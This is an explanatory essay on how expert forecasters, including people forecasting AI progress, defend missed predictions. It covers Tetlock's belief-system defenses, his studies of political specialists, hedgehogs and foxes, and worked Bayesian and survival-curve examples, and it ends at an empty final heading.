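# How expert forecasters defend missed predictions, and what AI forecasters say when their dates pass

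## What counts as a missed prediction, and the ways to explain one

A belief-system defense is an explanation of a failed prediction that lets the forecaster keep the beliefs behind the prediction. The term comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' predictions for almost twenty years and asked the experts about the ones that failed. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he sorted their explanations into seven kinds. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) explain their misses in much the same ways.

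Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine came close. If someone had asked him that year what went wrong, he could have answered that he had counted on steady research money, which governments cut in the 1970s. He could have said that he was right about the direction and wrong only about the date. He could have said that by "capable" he meant such machines would be possible in principle, whether or not anyone built them. Or he could have said that nobody can predict the date of an invention two decades ahead.

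These replies are imaginary, but each could be true. The British government did cut its support for AI after a hostile official review in 1973, and American military funders cut theirs in the same decade. Machines have since taken over a good deal of work that only people could do in 1965, and the word "capable" is ambiguous. All of the replies are also compatible with the theory Simon was reasoning from, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules and that a computer can do this as well as a brain can. No one can judge between the replies without knowing what Simon had committed himself to.

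### What makes a prediction checkable

A checkable prediction has a claim, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. Simon gave a claim and a date but no resolution criterion. He also gave no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether he was nearly certain or thought the claim slightly more likely than not.

The most obvious thing a forecast needs is a date. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call forecasts without a time frame absurd, yet say that forecasters routinely make them (quoted in Econlib 2015). Tetlock's later research used questions with time frames, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 in the next twelve months. Even that question needs a resolution criterion, since the euro might touch $1.19 for a minute on one exchange and close the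 day at $1.21.

Gardner and Tetlock discuss a way of finding such gaps, the "clairvoyance test", in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). A question is clear if someone who sees the future perfectly could answer it without first asking what it means. Simon's sentence fails badly, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether "any work" includes nursing and plumbing, whether one machine has to do all of it, and whether a machine counts if it costs a hundred times what the worker does.

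In Tetlock's study of political experts, the question itself set what would count as a missed prediction. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each expert saw three possible outcomes, for example growth in GDP below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent, and divided ten points among them according to how likely each one was. Exactly one of the three outcomes has to happen, so an expert who put eight points on the top band cannot later claim to have meant growth of 2 percent.

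The points also serve as probabilities. An expert who gives an event 80 percent has allowed for its not happening, so one outcome cannot show that the 80 percent was a mistake, though a large number of outcomes can. Tetlock therefore scored experts on calibration. If an expert is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they gave 10 percent will occur, and so on up the scale. An expert can be well calibrated just by hedging everything, so Tetlock also scored discrimination, which rewards probabilities near 100 percent for events that happen and near 0 for events that don't.

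Most public forecasts about AI are single predictions, so there is no long series to score and a looser standard is needed. A forecaster has missed when the date arrives and the outcome, judged by the resolution criterion, is the opposite of what she had called more likely than not. This includes both expecting something that did not happen and ruling out something that did.

### Which date, and on what condition

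A forecast that a technology will arrive "by 2030" can mean several things. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and the single date newspapers report is a summary of that spread. Two common summaries are the median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode, the single year she thinks most likely. The two can be far apart, as in this invented forecast made at the end of 2026.

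| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 13% | 41% |
| 2030 | 9% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 3% each year | 80% |
| Later, or never | 20% | 100% |

Her most likely year is 2028, but her median is the end of 2030. The median usually falls after the most likely year because a technology can arrive many years late but cannot arrive before the present.

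Now suppose she tells a reporter "2028", and 2028 ends with no sign of the technology. This looks like a miss, but she had given that outcome a 72 percent chance. If she had said "2030" and that year had also passed without the technology, she would have given that outcome a 50 percent chance. In neither case had she said the event would probably happen by the year she named. If she made a mistake, it was giving a single year in place of the whole table.

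The same arithmetic explains why forecasters' dates slip even when they have learned nothing except that the event has not happened yet. At the end of 2028 she strikes out the first two rows, and 72 points of probability remain. Half of that is 36. The years 2029 and 2030 hold 22 points between them, and at 3 points a year the total passes 36 during 2035. Her median has moved by about five years in the space of two, and her most likely year is now 2029. A critic who sees only the two headline dates will think that she has changed her mind, or that she is dodging. She has in fact applied her original table consistently. (Whether the original table was any good is another matter.)

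An unconditional forecast gives the chance that something will happen, while a conditional forecast gives the chance that it will happen if something else does, as in "if spending on computer chips keeps doubling, there is a 90 percent chance of this by 2030." When the condition fails, the conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong.

The two kinds are linked by a simple rule:

P(event) = P(event | condition) × P(condition) + P(event | no condition) × P(no condition)

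The vertical bar means "given". If the forecaster gives the event a 90 percent chance with the doubling and a 20 percent chance without it, and thinks the doubling has a 60 percent chance of continuing, her unconditional forecast is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 62 percent. If she announces 90 percent and leaves out the condition, she greatly overstates how likely she thinks the event is, and her listeners will think she is predicting the doubling too.

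### Why one miss does not refute a theory

Even a prediction with all four parts in good order does not put a theory to the test alone. Simon's theory that thinking is symbol manipulation contains no dates. To get from it to 1985 he also had to assume something about how fast computers would improve, how many people would work on the problem and with what money, and how hard it would be to write down the rules for seeing a cup or walking across a room. Philosophers call these extra premises auxiliary assumptions. If T is the theory, A1 to An are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted outcome, the reasoning goes like this:

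1. If T and A1 and A2 and … and An are all true, then O.
2. O did not happen.
3. So at least one of T, A1, A2, …, An is false.

We can't use logic alone to go beyond the third line and identify the false member, so anyone who wants to keep T can give up one of the others. This is the Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued for it in physics, and the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who extended it to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. Quine also claimed that a person can hold on to any statement by making big enough changes elsewhere. Other philosophers, including Adolf Grünbaum, have disputed that stronger claim, but the weaker one is enough for the case of missed forecasts.

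Blaming a missed prediction on an assumption can be right. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had worked out from Newton's theory of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that every large planet was known. He calculated where another one would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune almost exactly there. When Mercury's orbit showed a discrepancy too, Le Verrier again kept Newton's theory and proposed a planet close to the sun, but nobody ever found it. Newton's theory was wrong in this case, and Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy in 1915. Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so the form of his reasoning cannot explain why he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

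A "defense" is a way to keep a theory by blaming the missed prediction on something else. Calling an explanation a defense doesn't imply that it is right or wrong. Tetlock regarded each defense as a potentially valid objection, even though it was tempting to dismiss it as an excuse.

### Tetlock's seven defenses

In an invented example, a forecaster in 2019 gives a 70 percent chance that driverless taxis will outnumber ordinary ones in her city by the end of 2025, and they don't. She could defend her forecast in seven ways, given below in the order LeCompte lists them in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book.

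- The unmet-conditions defense: the conditions the forecast assumed did not hold, so it was never tested. "I took it for granted that the state would license the cars, and it never did." LeCompte's wording for this one is that the test of the forecast was logically flawed.
- The exogenous-shock defense: an unforeseeable event from outside stopped what would otherwise have happened. "The companies were on schedule until the pandemic emptied the streets."
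- The close-call defense: it almost happened, so the forecaster was almost right. "The city council turned down the big fleet by a single vote."
- The off-on-timing defense: it has not happened yet, but it will. "Give it until 2029."
- The unpredictability defense: nobody can forecast such things, so the miss says nothing about the forecaster's view. "No one has ever managed to say when the public will take to a new machine."
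- The right-mistake defense: given the stakes, this was the better way to be wrong. "Better that the city retrained its taxi drivers too early than too late."
- The bad-luck defense: the odds were sound and the unlikely outcome occurred. "I said 70 percent, and three times in ten that means no."

People seldom use these terms. In the public talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) gave examples of how experts on the Iraq War spoke about their failed predictions. "It almost went my way" is a close-call defense, and "I'll be proved right later" is an off-on-timing defense. Experts who used the right-mistake defense described it in nearly those words.

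Some of the seven defenses are easy to confuse. A pandemic could fall under either of the first two, because the forecaster might say that she had assumed normal conditions. If she claims unmet conditions, she means that the "if" in her forecast was never satisfied, so the forecast doesn't apply. An exogenous shock is the claim that everything she had relied on was in place and events were moving her way until something from outside interfered. The close-call and off-on-timing defenses are also similar, but a forecaster can claim a close call even when the outcome is no longer possible, while claiming to be off on timing commits her to a new prediction.

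Two of the defenses do not blame an assumption. A forecaster who pleads bad luck, for example, need not say that anything she believed was false. A reasonable judgment can still turn out wrong, as any poker player knows. A passage from *Superforecasting*, quoted in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, applies this principle to the judgment that American intelligence agencies made about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. It is easy to tell afterwards whether that judgment was correct but hard to tell whether it was reasonable, so people answer the first question and believe they have answered the second.

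A forecaster who uses the right-mistake defense admits the error but asks to be judged on the error's consequences instead of the forecast's accuracy. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) contrast two aims in forecasting. In their own work with skilled amateur forecasters, they tried to catch as many real events as possible while raising few false alarms. The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors care most about warnings of system-wide disaster and accept a high rate of false alarms to get them, much as people accept a smoke detector that sometimes goes off when they burn toast. The defense is reasonable for a forecaster who was sounding an alarm, but much less so if she had offered her 70 percent as a plain estimate of what would happen.

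### Two additions to the list

Forecasts about AI call for two more categories. Neither is among the seven that LeCompte reports from Tetlock's book.

The first is the prevented-itself defense, in which the forecaster says the event didn't happen because people acted on the warning. The taxi forecaster might say, "My forecast frightened the drivers' union into lobbying for the law that kept the cars out." People who study intelligence work call this a self-negating prophecy. If an analyst had had information good enough to act on before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities would have stopped them, and her warning would have been remembered as a false alarm. This defense is best suited to warnings, since people who issue warnings usually hope that someone will act on them. It differs from an exogenous shock in that a response to the forecast stopped the event.

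The second is redefinition, which means saying after the date that the prediction meant something narrower or looser than its words. For example, a forecaster might say, "By taxis I meant the ones on the airport run, and there the driverless cars are ahead." The term is not Tetlock's. His method left little room for redefinition, because the experts had agreed to the three outcomes before they assigned any points. A forecaster who speaks to a newspaper or a conference has made no such agreement. She may well have had the narrower meaning in mind, since people do speak loosely, and Simon may well have too when he said "capable". But nobody else can check unless she wrote down a resolution criterion at the time.

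## Political experts who were wrong about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada

In a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, Tetlock measured how strongly experts endorse these defenses after a miss. He asked specialists on three countries for five-year forecasts and went back to them after the five years had passed. In 1988 he asked 38 specialists on the Soviet Union whether the Communist Party would tighten or lose its hold on the country. In 1989 he asked 26 specialists on South Africa a similar question about white minority rule, and in 1992 he asked 29 specialists on Canada whether Quebec, the mostly French-speaking province, would break away. About 78 percent of the participants gave a second interview.

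The Communist Party lost power in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. The South African government released Nelson Mandela in 1990, and in April 1994 his party won the first election in which South Africans of every race could vote. In October 1995 Quebecers rejected sovereignty by 50.6 percent to 49.4, so Quebec stayed in Canada. Specialists who had expected the Party to grow more authoritarian, white rule to last or harden, or Canada to break up were wrong.

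In the second interview the specialists rated each defense on a nine-point scale. Tetlock collected ratings from those who had been right as well as those who had been wrong, so the two groups could be compared. For example, a specialist who had expected the Party to tighten its control could use the close-call defense by pointing to August 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and failed within three days. Had they succeeded, the forecast might have come true. A specialist who had expected the Party to weaken would be judging the same coup, so if both considered only how close it came to succeeding, their ratings should be about the same.

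| Forecast | Specialists | Close-call rating, inaccurate forecasters | Close-call rating, accurate forecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1988 | 38 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| South Africa, 1989 | 26 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Canada, 1992 | 29 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

For the Soviet Union and South Africa, the ratings differ by nearly three points. Experts who had been wrong about South Africa tended to say that the country could easily have gone the other way without two exceptional leaders, Mandela and the last white president, F. W. de Klerk. Experts who had been right were much less inclined to think that the outcome had depended on such things.

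The two groups nearly agree on Canada, where only about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million separated the two sides in 1995. Even a specialist who had confidently expected Canada to survive could hardly deny that this was close. There is no comparable number for a failed coup or a president's character. This pattern fits the idea that experts let their own record influence their judgment when the facts leave room for it.

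There is also an innocent explanation. A specialist who predicted in 1988 that the Party would tighten its grip presumably thought the hardliners were strong, and so had good reason to believe that their coup nearly worked. The groups are also small. Even if the 26 South Africa specialists had split evenly, each average would rest on at most 13 people.

Ratings of the off-on-timing defense also differ by country. Canada specialists who had missed gave it 8.0, close to the top of the scale, while those who had been right gave it 4.4. The two groups of South Africa specialists did not differ. This pattern roughly fits the state of each country at the second interview. Quebec's separatists had just lost by a percentage point and could try again, so it was reasonable to say "not yet". In South Africa, the old government had handed over power, and few people of any persuasion expected it to return.

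Tetlock also asked the specialists how confident they now were in their understanding of the forces at work. On a nine-point scale, those who had been wrong averaged 6.5 and those who had been right averaged 6.8. One would expect a larger gap, at least among people who had been sure of themselves, even though a single miss should not destroy anyone's confidence in a theory.

### Who holds on to a failed forecast

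Some experts did lower their confidence. To find out what set them apart, Tetlock looked at need for closure, the psychologists' term for how badly a person wants a question settled. People with a high need for closure accept the first adequate explanation and keep it even when strong evidence contradicts it.

Tetlock measured it with eight statements, adapted from a longer scale by the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster. Experts rated how much they agreed that, for example, they dislike questions with many possible answers. Agreeing with some of the other statements, such as one about usually being able to see how both sides in a conflict could be right, lowered an expert's score.

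Because people can misjudge their own minds, Tetlock added a measure that did not depend on self-description. He asked the experts whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was, and two raters scored the answers from 1 to 7. They gave a 1 to answers that named only forces pushing in one direction, a 3 to answers that named opposing forces, a 5 to answers that also explained how those forces fit together, and a 7 to answers that placed the whole problem in a wider system. The raters did not know Tetlock's hypotheses or who had written which answer, and their scores agreed well (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Experts with a high need for closure tended to score low, and Tetlock merged the two measures into one.

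Experts with a higher need for closure endorsed the defenses more strongly, but only when their forecasts had failed. If these experts just liked firm statements, or agreed with whatever an interviewer read out, they would also have endorsed the defenses more strongly after a success.

Tetlock then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. If experts with a high need for closure stay more confident after a miss, but the difference shrinks between experts who endorsed the defenses equally, then the defenses probably account for part of it. His results suggest that they do. Among experts whose predictions had missed, those who strongly endorsed the defenses tended to keep their confidence, while those who did not endorse them tended to lose some.

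This evidence is weaker than it may sound because the ratings of the defenses and of confidence come from the same interview. The experts' confidence could have shaped how they rated the defenses. An expert who is still sure of her theory for some other reason will find it easy to believe that only a fluke stopped its prediction from coming true. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to change how readily experts can use a defense and then measure their confidence, which Tetlock did not do.

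Tetlock extended the work in a 1999 paper, which listed five of the seven defenses and found that experts who had been more confident in a forecast relied more on defenses when it failed. A later version, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (Tetlock, 2002), concludes that overconfidence and clinging to old beliefs were common among all the experts, and more pronounced among those who strongly preferred simple explanations and closed questions.

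### Hedgehogs and foxes

In his 2005 book, Tetlock described the same contrast with terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs are experts who know one big thing and try to explain everything with it. Foxes know many smaller things, combine them, and distrust grand theories. The labels describe how people think and have little to do with politics, so hedgehogs can be found on both the left and the right. LeCompte reports that foxes forecast better in both the short and long term, and that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own fields.

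Tetlock also measured how much each kind of expert learned from an outcome. Beforehand, experts had estimated how likely the outcome was if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. Tetlock could then use Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence, to calculate how much they should change their beliefs. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, and LeCompte both report from the book that after a surprise, foxes made 59 percent of the required change and hedgehogs made 19 percent. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in a view that had just failed.

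When their forecasts succeeded, according to LeCompte, hedgehogs made 80 percent of the required change and foxes made 60 percent. So foxes learn about equally slowly from success and failure, while hedgehogs learn quickly from success and hardly at all from failure.

In an invented example, a fox and a hedgehog each start by giving their theory a 50 percent chance of being true. A successful forecast should raise that to 80 percent, and a failure that is equally strong evidence against the theory should then bring it back to 50. The fox ends up at about 48. The hedgehog rises to 74 after the success and drops only to about 68 after the failure. After enough forecasts like these, he will be nearly certain of a theory that has failed as often as it has succeeded, even though he never completely ignored a result.

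Foxes have their own weakness, which is a tendency to overestimate the likelihood of scenarios they imagine in detail. In a 2001 study, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow had experts imagine other ways the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 could have ended. This made the peaceful outcome seem less inevitable, which was a useful check on hindsight. But when people break a possibility down into detailed stories, they tend to give each story too much weight, and experts with a low need for closure were the most prone to this. In the book's scenario exercises, foxes gave probabilities that summed to well over 100 percent. LeCompte adds that, on limited evidence, the exercises made their forecasts worse.

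The economist John Cochrane also defends hedgehogs. Gardner and Tetlock report his argument in the Cato Unbound exchange: hedgehogs are good at seeing what causes what, so their strength is conditional forecasts, and the exercises in the 2005 book did not capture this. This amounts to the unmet-conditions defense applied to hedgehogs in general. A hedgehog who understands exactly how a tax cut affects growth will still forecast growth badly if he cannot tell whether the cut will pass. The argument could explain a good part of the difference in accuracy, but it does much less to explain why the same people take 80 percent of the lesson from a success and 19 percent from a failure.

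### Partial credit for near misses

If some wrong predictions were almost right, a fair scorer might give partial credit for them. Tetlock tried this, along with several other concessions, to see whether hedgehogs would catch up.

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who gave 90 percent to a breakup that never came scores 0.81. If the scorer decides that the breakup nearly happened and counts the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, the expert's score improves to 0.36, or (0.9 − 0.3)². A fair scorer must make the same adjustment for a rival who gave the breakup only 10 percent, and her score worsens from 0.01 to 0.04.

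LeCompte reports that partial credit helped the hedgehogs because they had more misses to excuse, but Tetlock had to make the credit implausibly large to close their gap with the foxes completely. The other concessions also failed. Hedgehogs made more forecasts of 0 or 100 percent, but too many of these were wrong for extra points on the correct ones to make up for them. Adjusting for question difficulty helped both groups, so the foxes stayed ahead. Experts sometimes disputed whether an event had occurred, but this didn't matter either, because foxes did so about as often as hedgehogs.

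A more recent test included Quebec. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how likely various borders were to change, through secession or otherwise, within 5, 10 and 25 years. After the last of these deadlines passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, first against what had happened and then against altered histories in which Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away. The errors were slightly larger in the altered histories. Forecasters who had published on secession and border disputes did no better than the others in the real history, and using the altered histories did not significantly change that result.

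The forecasters had also estimated the risk that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and here the experts had been clearly more accurate than the others. They stayed ahead when Tetlock and colleagues pretended that Iran had acquired the bomb. But they had also given a lower chance of nuclear war than the others did, and in an imagined history with a nuclear war before 2007 their Brier score on that question is 0.85, against 0.73 for non-experts. In the real history the scores were 0.01 and 0.06. Whether near misses help an expert or ruin her therefore depends on which ones the scorer counts. Forecasters who defend themselves naturally bring up the ones that help. (The 1997 exercise was small and rushed, as its authors acknowledge, with about a minute for each country.)

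### Reasons to suspect bias

Any of the defenses can be correct, as Tetlock cautioned. The 1991 coup might have succeeded with more competent plotters. De Klerk became president in 1989 after his predecessor had a stroke that no specialist on South Africa could have foreseen.

Some of the evidence for bias is equally consistent with the experts' defenses being sound. Confident experts may defend themselves more because they have more to lose, or because they had better reasons for their forecasts to begin with, in which case a fluke is the more likely explanation for the miss. The evidence on need for closure is ambiguous too, since a person can be stubborn about a theory that is true.

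LeCompte reports that experts who claimed near misses for themselves would not let their rivals do the same. This double standard is harder to explain away, because whether an event almost happened does not depend on who predicted it. An expert who thinks that accidents often shape politics should accept that explanation for her rivals' missed predictions too, and should also consider how many of her own predictions came true by accident.

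Tetlock found something similar in the first study of the 1998 paper, where he showed experts on world politics counterfactuals that threatened their theories. One such theory holds that when a state grows too powerful, others unite against it, which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Experts who believed this resisted the idea that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. They seldom denied that Göring could have done so. More often they said that it would have made no difference in the end. Experts with a high need for closure were the most resistant, but in the study of failed forecasts they were the most likely to say that small accidents had changed the course of history. The paper's subtitle, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right," refers to this contrast.

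LeCompte notes that experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate, and that hedgehogs did this more than foxes. An expert who remembers an 80 percent forecast as 60 percent has a smaller error to defend, and she may be sincere. Experts also held new evidence to a higher standard when it contradicted their views. Foxes admitted this with some reluctance, while hedgehogs argued that established knowledge deserves the extra protection.

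This evidence shows that the experts were biased as a group, but not whether a particular Soviet specialist was wrong to bring up the coup.

The ratings are also limited because Tetlock gave his experts the defenses and asked how far they agreed. A 7.0 shows that they found the close-call defense convincing once they had heard it, but it does not show how many would have thought of it unprompted. An expert might also agree with five defenses in an interview but use only one in an article. The ratings are therefore not comparable to a count of the defenses that forecasters offer in public.

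Tetlock told Brooke Gladstone, in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements whose members help them come up with defenses. He also said that hedgehogs make more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, though they are less accurate on average. Members of a movement can therefore usually cite at least one spectacular success while explaining the failures.

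### The forecasts seen from 2026

Roughly three decades have now passed in which the "not yet" forecasts could have come true.

White minority rule has not returned to South Africa, so anyone who told Tetlock in the 1990s that it would was wrong. Mandela's party, the African National Congress, lost its majority in the 2024 election and went on to govern in a coalition.

Russia is a harder case because authoritarian rule returned without the Communist Party regaining power. The party's candidate lost the 1996 presidential election, and it has since become a tolerated opposition. Vladimir Putin has led the country since the turn of the century, and in 2020 he changed the constitution so that he could stay until 2036. A specialist who said in 1993 that Russia would return to authoritarian rule turned out to be right. But the 1988 forecast was about the Communist Party over five years, and it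 is still wrong. To argue that Putin's rule fulfilled it, the specialist would have to combine the off-on-timing defense with redefinition.

The Canada specialists whose predictions were wrong had endorsed the off-on-timing defense most strongly. Quebec is still a province and has not held a referendum on leaving Canada since 1995. The Parti Québécois, which organized the 1980 and 1995 referendums, has promised a third by 2030 if it wins the provincial election due on 5 October 2026. Even after a win, Quebec could leave only after a referendum and negotiations.

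The belief that Quebec will leave one day is not absurd. Of the 40 border questions that Tetlock asked in 1997, nine had ended in a change by 2022, though Canada's was not among them and he had picked places where a change was at least imaginable. But the claim that "it will still happen", which was rated 8.0, has no date, so the passing of time can't prove it wrong. The forecasts from 1992 covered five years, so if Quebec seceded in 2030, it would be 33 years after their deadline.

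## When a defense is justified

Judging a single defense, such as one Soviet specialist's appeal to the 1991 coup, requires working out how much the miss should lower confidence in the forecaster's view, and then how much smaller that drop should be if the defense is true.

### How far a miss should move a belief

The invented forecaster from earlier gave a 70 percent chance in 2019 that driverless taxis would outnumber ordinary ones in her city by the end of 2025. Suppose she held a fast view, that the technology was nearly ready, and a rival held a slow view, on which the same event had only a 10 percent chance. An onlooker at the time thought one of the two was right but had no idea which, so he gave each view 50 percent. At the end of 2025, driverless taxis did not outnumber ordinary ones.

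He can use Bayes' theorem to calculate what to believe now. The theorem comes from writing the chance that two things are both true in two ways. The chance that the fast view is right and the forecast misses equals the chance that the view is right times the chance of a miss if it is. It also equals the chance of a miss times the chance that the view is right given a miss:

P(fast) × P(miss | fast) = P(miss) × P(fast | miss)

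A miss can come about on either view, so P(miss) is the sum of P(fast) × P(miss | fast) and P(slow) × P(miss | slow). Dividing both sides by that sum gives the theorem:

P(fast | miss) = P(fast) × P(miss | fast) / [P(fast) × P(miss | fast) + P(slow) × P(miss | slow)]

A miss had a 30 percent chance if the fast view was right and a 90 percent chance if the slow view was right. Both views started at 50 percent, so the miss lowers the probability of the fast view to 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60, or 25 percent.

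The size of the fall depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome on the fast view divided by its probability on the rival view. Here it is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, so even odds become odds of one to three. The onlooker learns little from a miss that both sides thought fairly likely. If the rival had given the event 60 percent, for example, the ratio would have been 0.3 / 0.4, and the fast view would have fallen only to 43 percent.

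Now suppose the forecaster says that a shock got in the way, and the onlooker agrees that there was a 50 percent chance of an outside shock that would have blocked the taxis on either view. In an imagined set of 200 cities, the fast view is true in 100 and the slow view is true in the other 100. Shocks stop the taxis in 50 cities of each kind. Of the 50 fast cities without a shock, 15 (30 percent) miss anyway. Of the 50 slow cities without a shock, 45 (90 percent) miss. That gives 65 misses in fast cities and 95 in slow ones, so the chance that the fast view is true after a miss is 65 / 160, or about 41 percent.

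The shock defense therefore restores about 16 of the 25 lost points. Even if the onlooker were certain of the shock, the fast view would only return to 50 percent, so a shock cannot justify an expert becoming more confident after a miss, as some hedgehogs did. Collins reports that hedgehogs made an average of 19 percent of the required change, compared with 59 percent for foxes. Making 19 percent of the required change here would leave the fast view at about 45 percent, which is reasonable only if the chance of a blocking shock was about 72 percent.

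### Shocks and unmet conditions

The calculation assumes that the shock was equally likely on both views. A pandemic probably meets that condition, since viruses spread regardless of how good driverless cars are. But suppose the companies failed because investors withdrew their money. The chance of that was perhaps 20 percent on the fast view, where the cars nearly work, and 60 percent on the slow view, where they keep disappointing people. If everyone can see that investors withdrew and that no taxis could have run without their money, the onlooker should update on the withdrawal itself. The fast view then gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent, the same as before she offered any defense.

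If Simon had blamed the funding cuts of the 1970s for his missed prediction, his defense would have had this problem. The British review criticized AI researchers for their lack of results, so slow progress partly caused the cuts.

A forecaster should also have allowed for the chance of shocks in her forecast. People who hear "70 percent" take it as the chance that the taxis will arrive in the real world, where recessions and pandemics happen. If she meant 70 percent assuming no shocks, and there was a 20 percent chance of a shock big enough to stop the taxis, she should have said 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. After the shock she can fairly say that it didn't disprove her view of the technology, but her forecast was still too high. If her 70 percent did allow for shocks, the pandemic was part of the 30 percent chance she gave to being wrong. And if she decides that such shocks are more common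 than she had thought, she has to lower her other forecasts too.

When a forecaster defends a missed prediction by saying that its condition was not met, the difficulty is agreeing on whether it was. Gardner and Tetlock point out in the Cato Unbound exchange that governments seldom enact a policy exactly as a forecaster had in mind. If they enact something close to it and the predicted result does not follow, she has "a lot of wiggle room" to say that her condition was never met. Her defense is much stronger if she said in advance what would count as meeting it, for example "a state license for at least 500 cars by the end of 2022".

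Forecasters easily overlook that each condition they add makes a forecast less likely to apply. If a forecast depends on five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance, all five will hold only about one time in three, so the forecast will not apply about two times in three. Gardner and Tetlock cite evidence that experts judge probabilities less accurately as the combinations of events become more complex. People will even rate a dam collapse in California that causes mass drowning as more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, which can't be right because the second includes the first.

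### Three forecasts of five years

An off-on-timing defense calls for a different calculation because it claims that the event will still happen. Suppose three forecasters each give a technology a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and it doesn't. How long each should now expect to wait depends on how she had spread her probability over the later years.

Let S(t) be the chance that the event has not happened after t years. For all three forecasters, S(5) = ½. The median further wait, w, is the time S then takes to halve again, so S(5 + w) = ¼.

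One forecaster spreads her probability evenly over ten years, so the chance that the event hasn't happened by year t is S(t) = 1 − t/10. If it hasn't happened after five years, her median remaining wait, w, solves 1 − (5 + w)/10 = ¼, which gives w = 2.5 years. She thinks of progress as a search for a key that is certainly in one of ten drawers, so each empty drawer leaves fewer to open. She has good reason to say "any time now", but she has also committed herself to a deadline, because her forecast gives the event no chance of happening after year ten.

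Another forecaster believes that the event has the same chance of happening every year and that she knows this chance. Then S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate. A median of five years means that λ = ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139, and solving for w gives five years again. *Quantitative and empirical demonstration of the Matthew effect* (2008), a study of how long careers last, uses the same formula for careers that are equally likely to end at any moment. Applied to a technology, it means that everyone is waiting for a lucky breakthrough and that past work brings it no closer. This forecaster can say "five years away" every year without contradicting herself. But on her forecast, the chance of 30 years passing without the event is only 1 in 64, so if that happened, most people would suspect that she had the rate wrong.

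The remaining forecaster also believes in a constant rate, but she doesn't know what it is because she doesn't know how hard the problem is. She considers every possible rate and gives the lower ones more weight, using an exponential prior with density 5e^(−5λ), which has an average of 0.2 a year. To get her S(t), one averages e^(−λt) over all the rates:

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × 5e^(−5λ) dλ = 5 / (5 + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity

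Solving 5 / (10 + w) = ¼ gives w = 10 years. She treats each year without the event as evidence that the problem is hard, so after five such years her average estimate of the rate has halved to 0.1.

| Forecast | S(t) | Chance in year 1 | Chance in year 6, if nothing yet | Median further wait after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over ten years | 1 − t/10 | 10% | 20% | 2.5 years |
| Known constant chance | e^(−0.139t) | 13% | 13% | 5 years |
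| Unknown constant chance | 5/(5 + t) | 17% | 9% | 10 years |

With an unknown rate, the median further wait after t years is 5 + t years, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes. This resembles Lindy's law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, states the law as an expected remaining life proportional to present age. The resemblance holds only for medians. The average further wait, called "mean residual life" in *A Generalized One Parameter Polynomial Exponential Generator Family of Distributions* (2020), is 2.5 years for the even spread and 7.2 for the known rate, but infinite for the unknown rate because the very low rates imply enormously long waits.

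Five years without the event cannot show which of the three forecasters is right, because each gave that outcome a 50 percent chance. After ten years without it, the forecast that spread the probability evenly is plainly wrong, but the forecast with a known rate gave that outcome a 25 percent chance, and the one with an unknown rate gave it 33 percent.

A forecaster can reasonably say "it will still happen, and soon" if she had grounds to think the work was progressing towards a known endpoint. If she said "five years" on a hunch, her case is closer to one where the rate is unknown, and she should push her date back by a decade instead of a year or two.

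All three forecasts also assume that the event will eventually happen. If the forecaster with the even spread had reserved 10 percent for "never" and spread the other 90 evenly over the ten years, the probability of "never" would rise to 18 percent after five years without the event and 53 percent after nine.

### Close calls and bad luck

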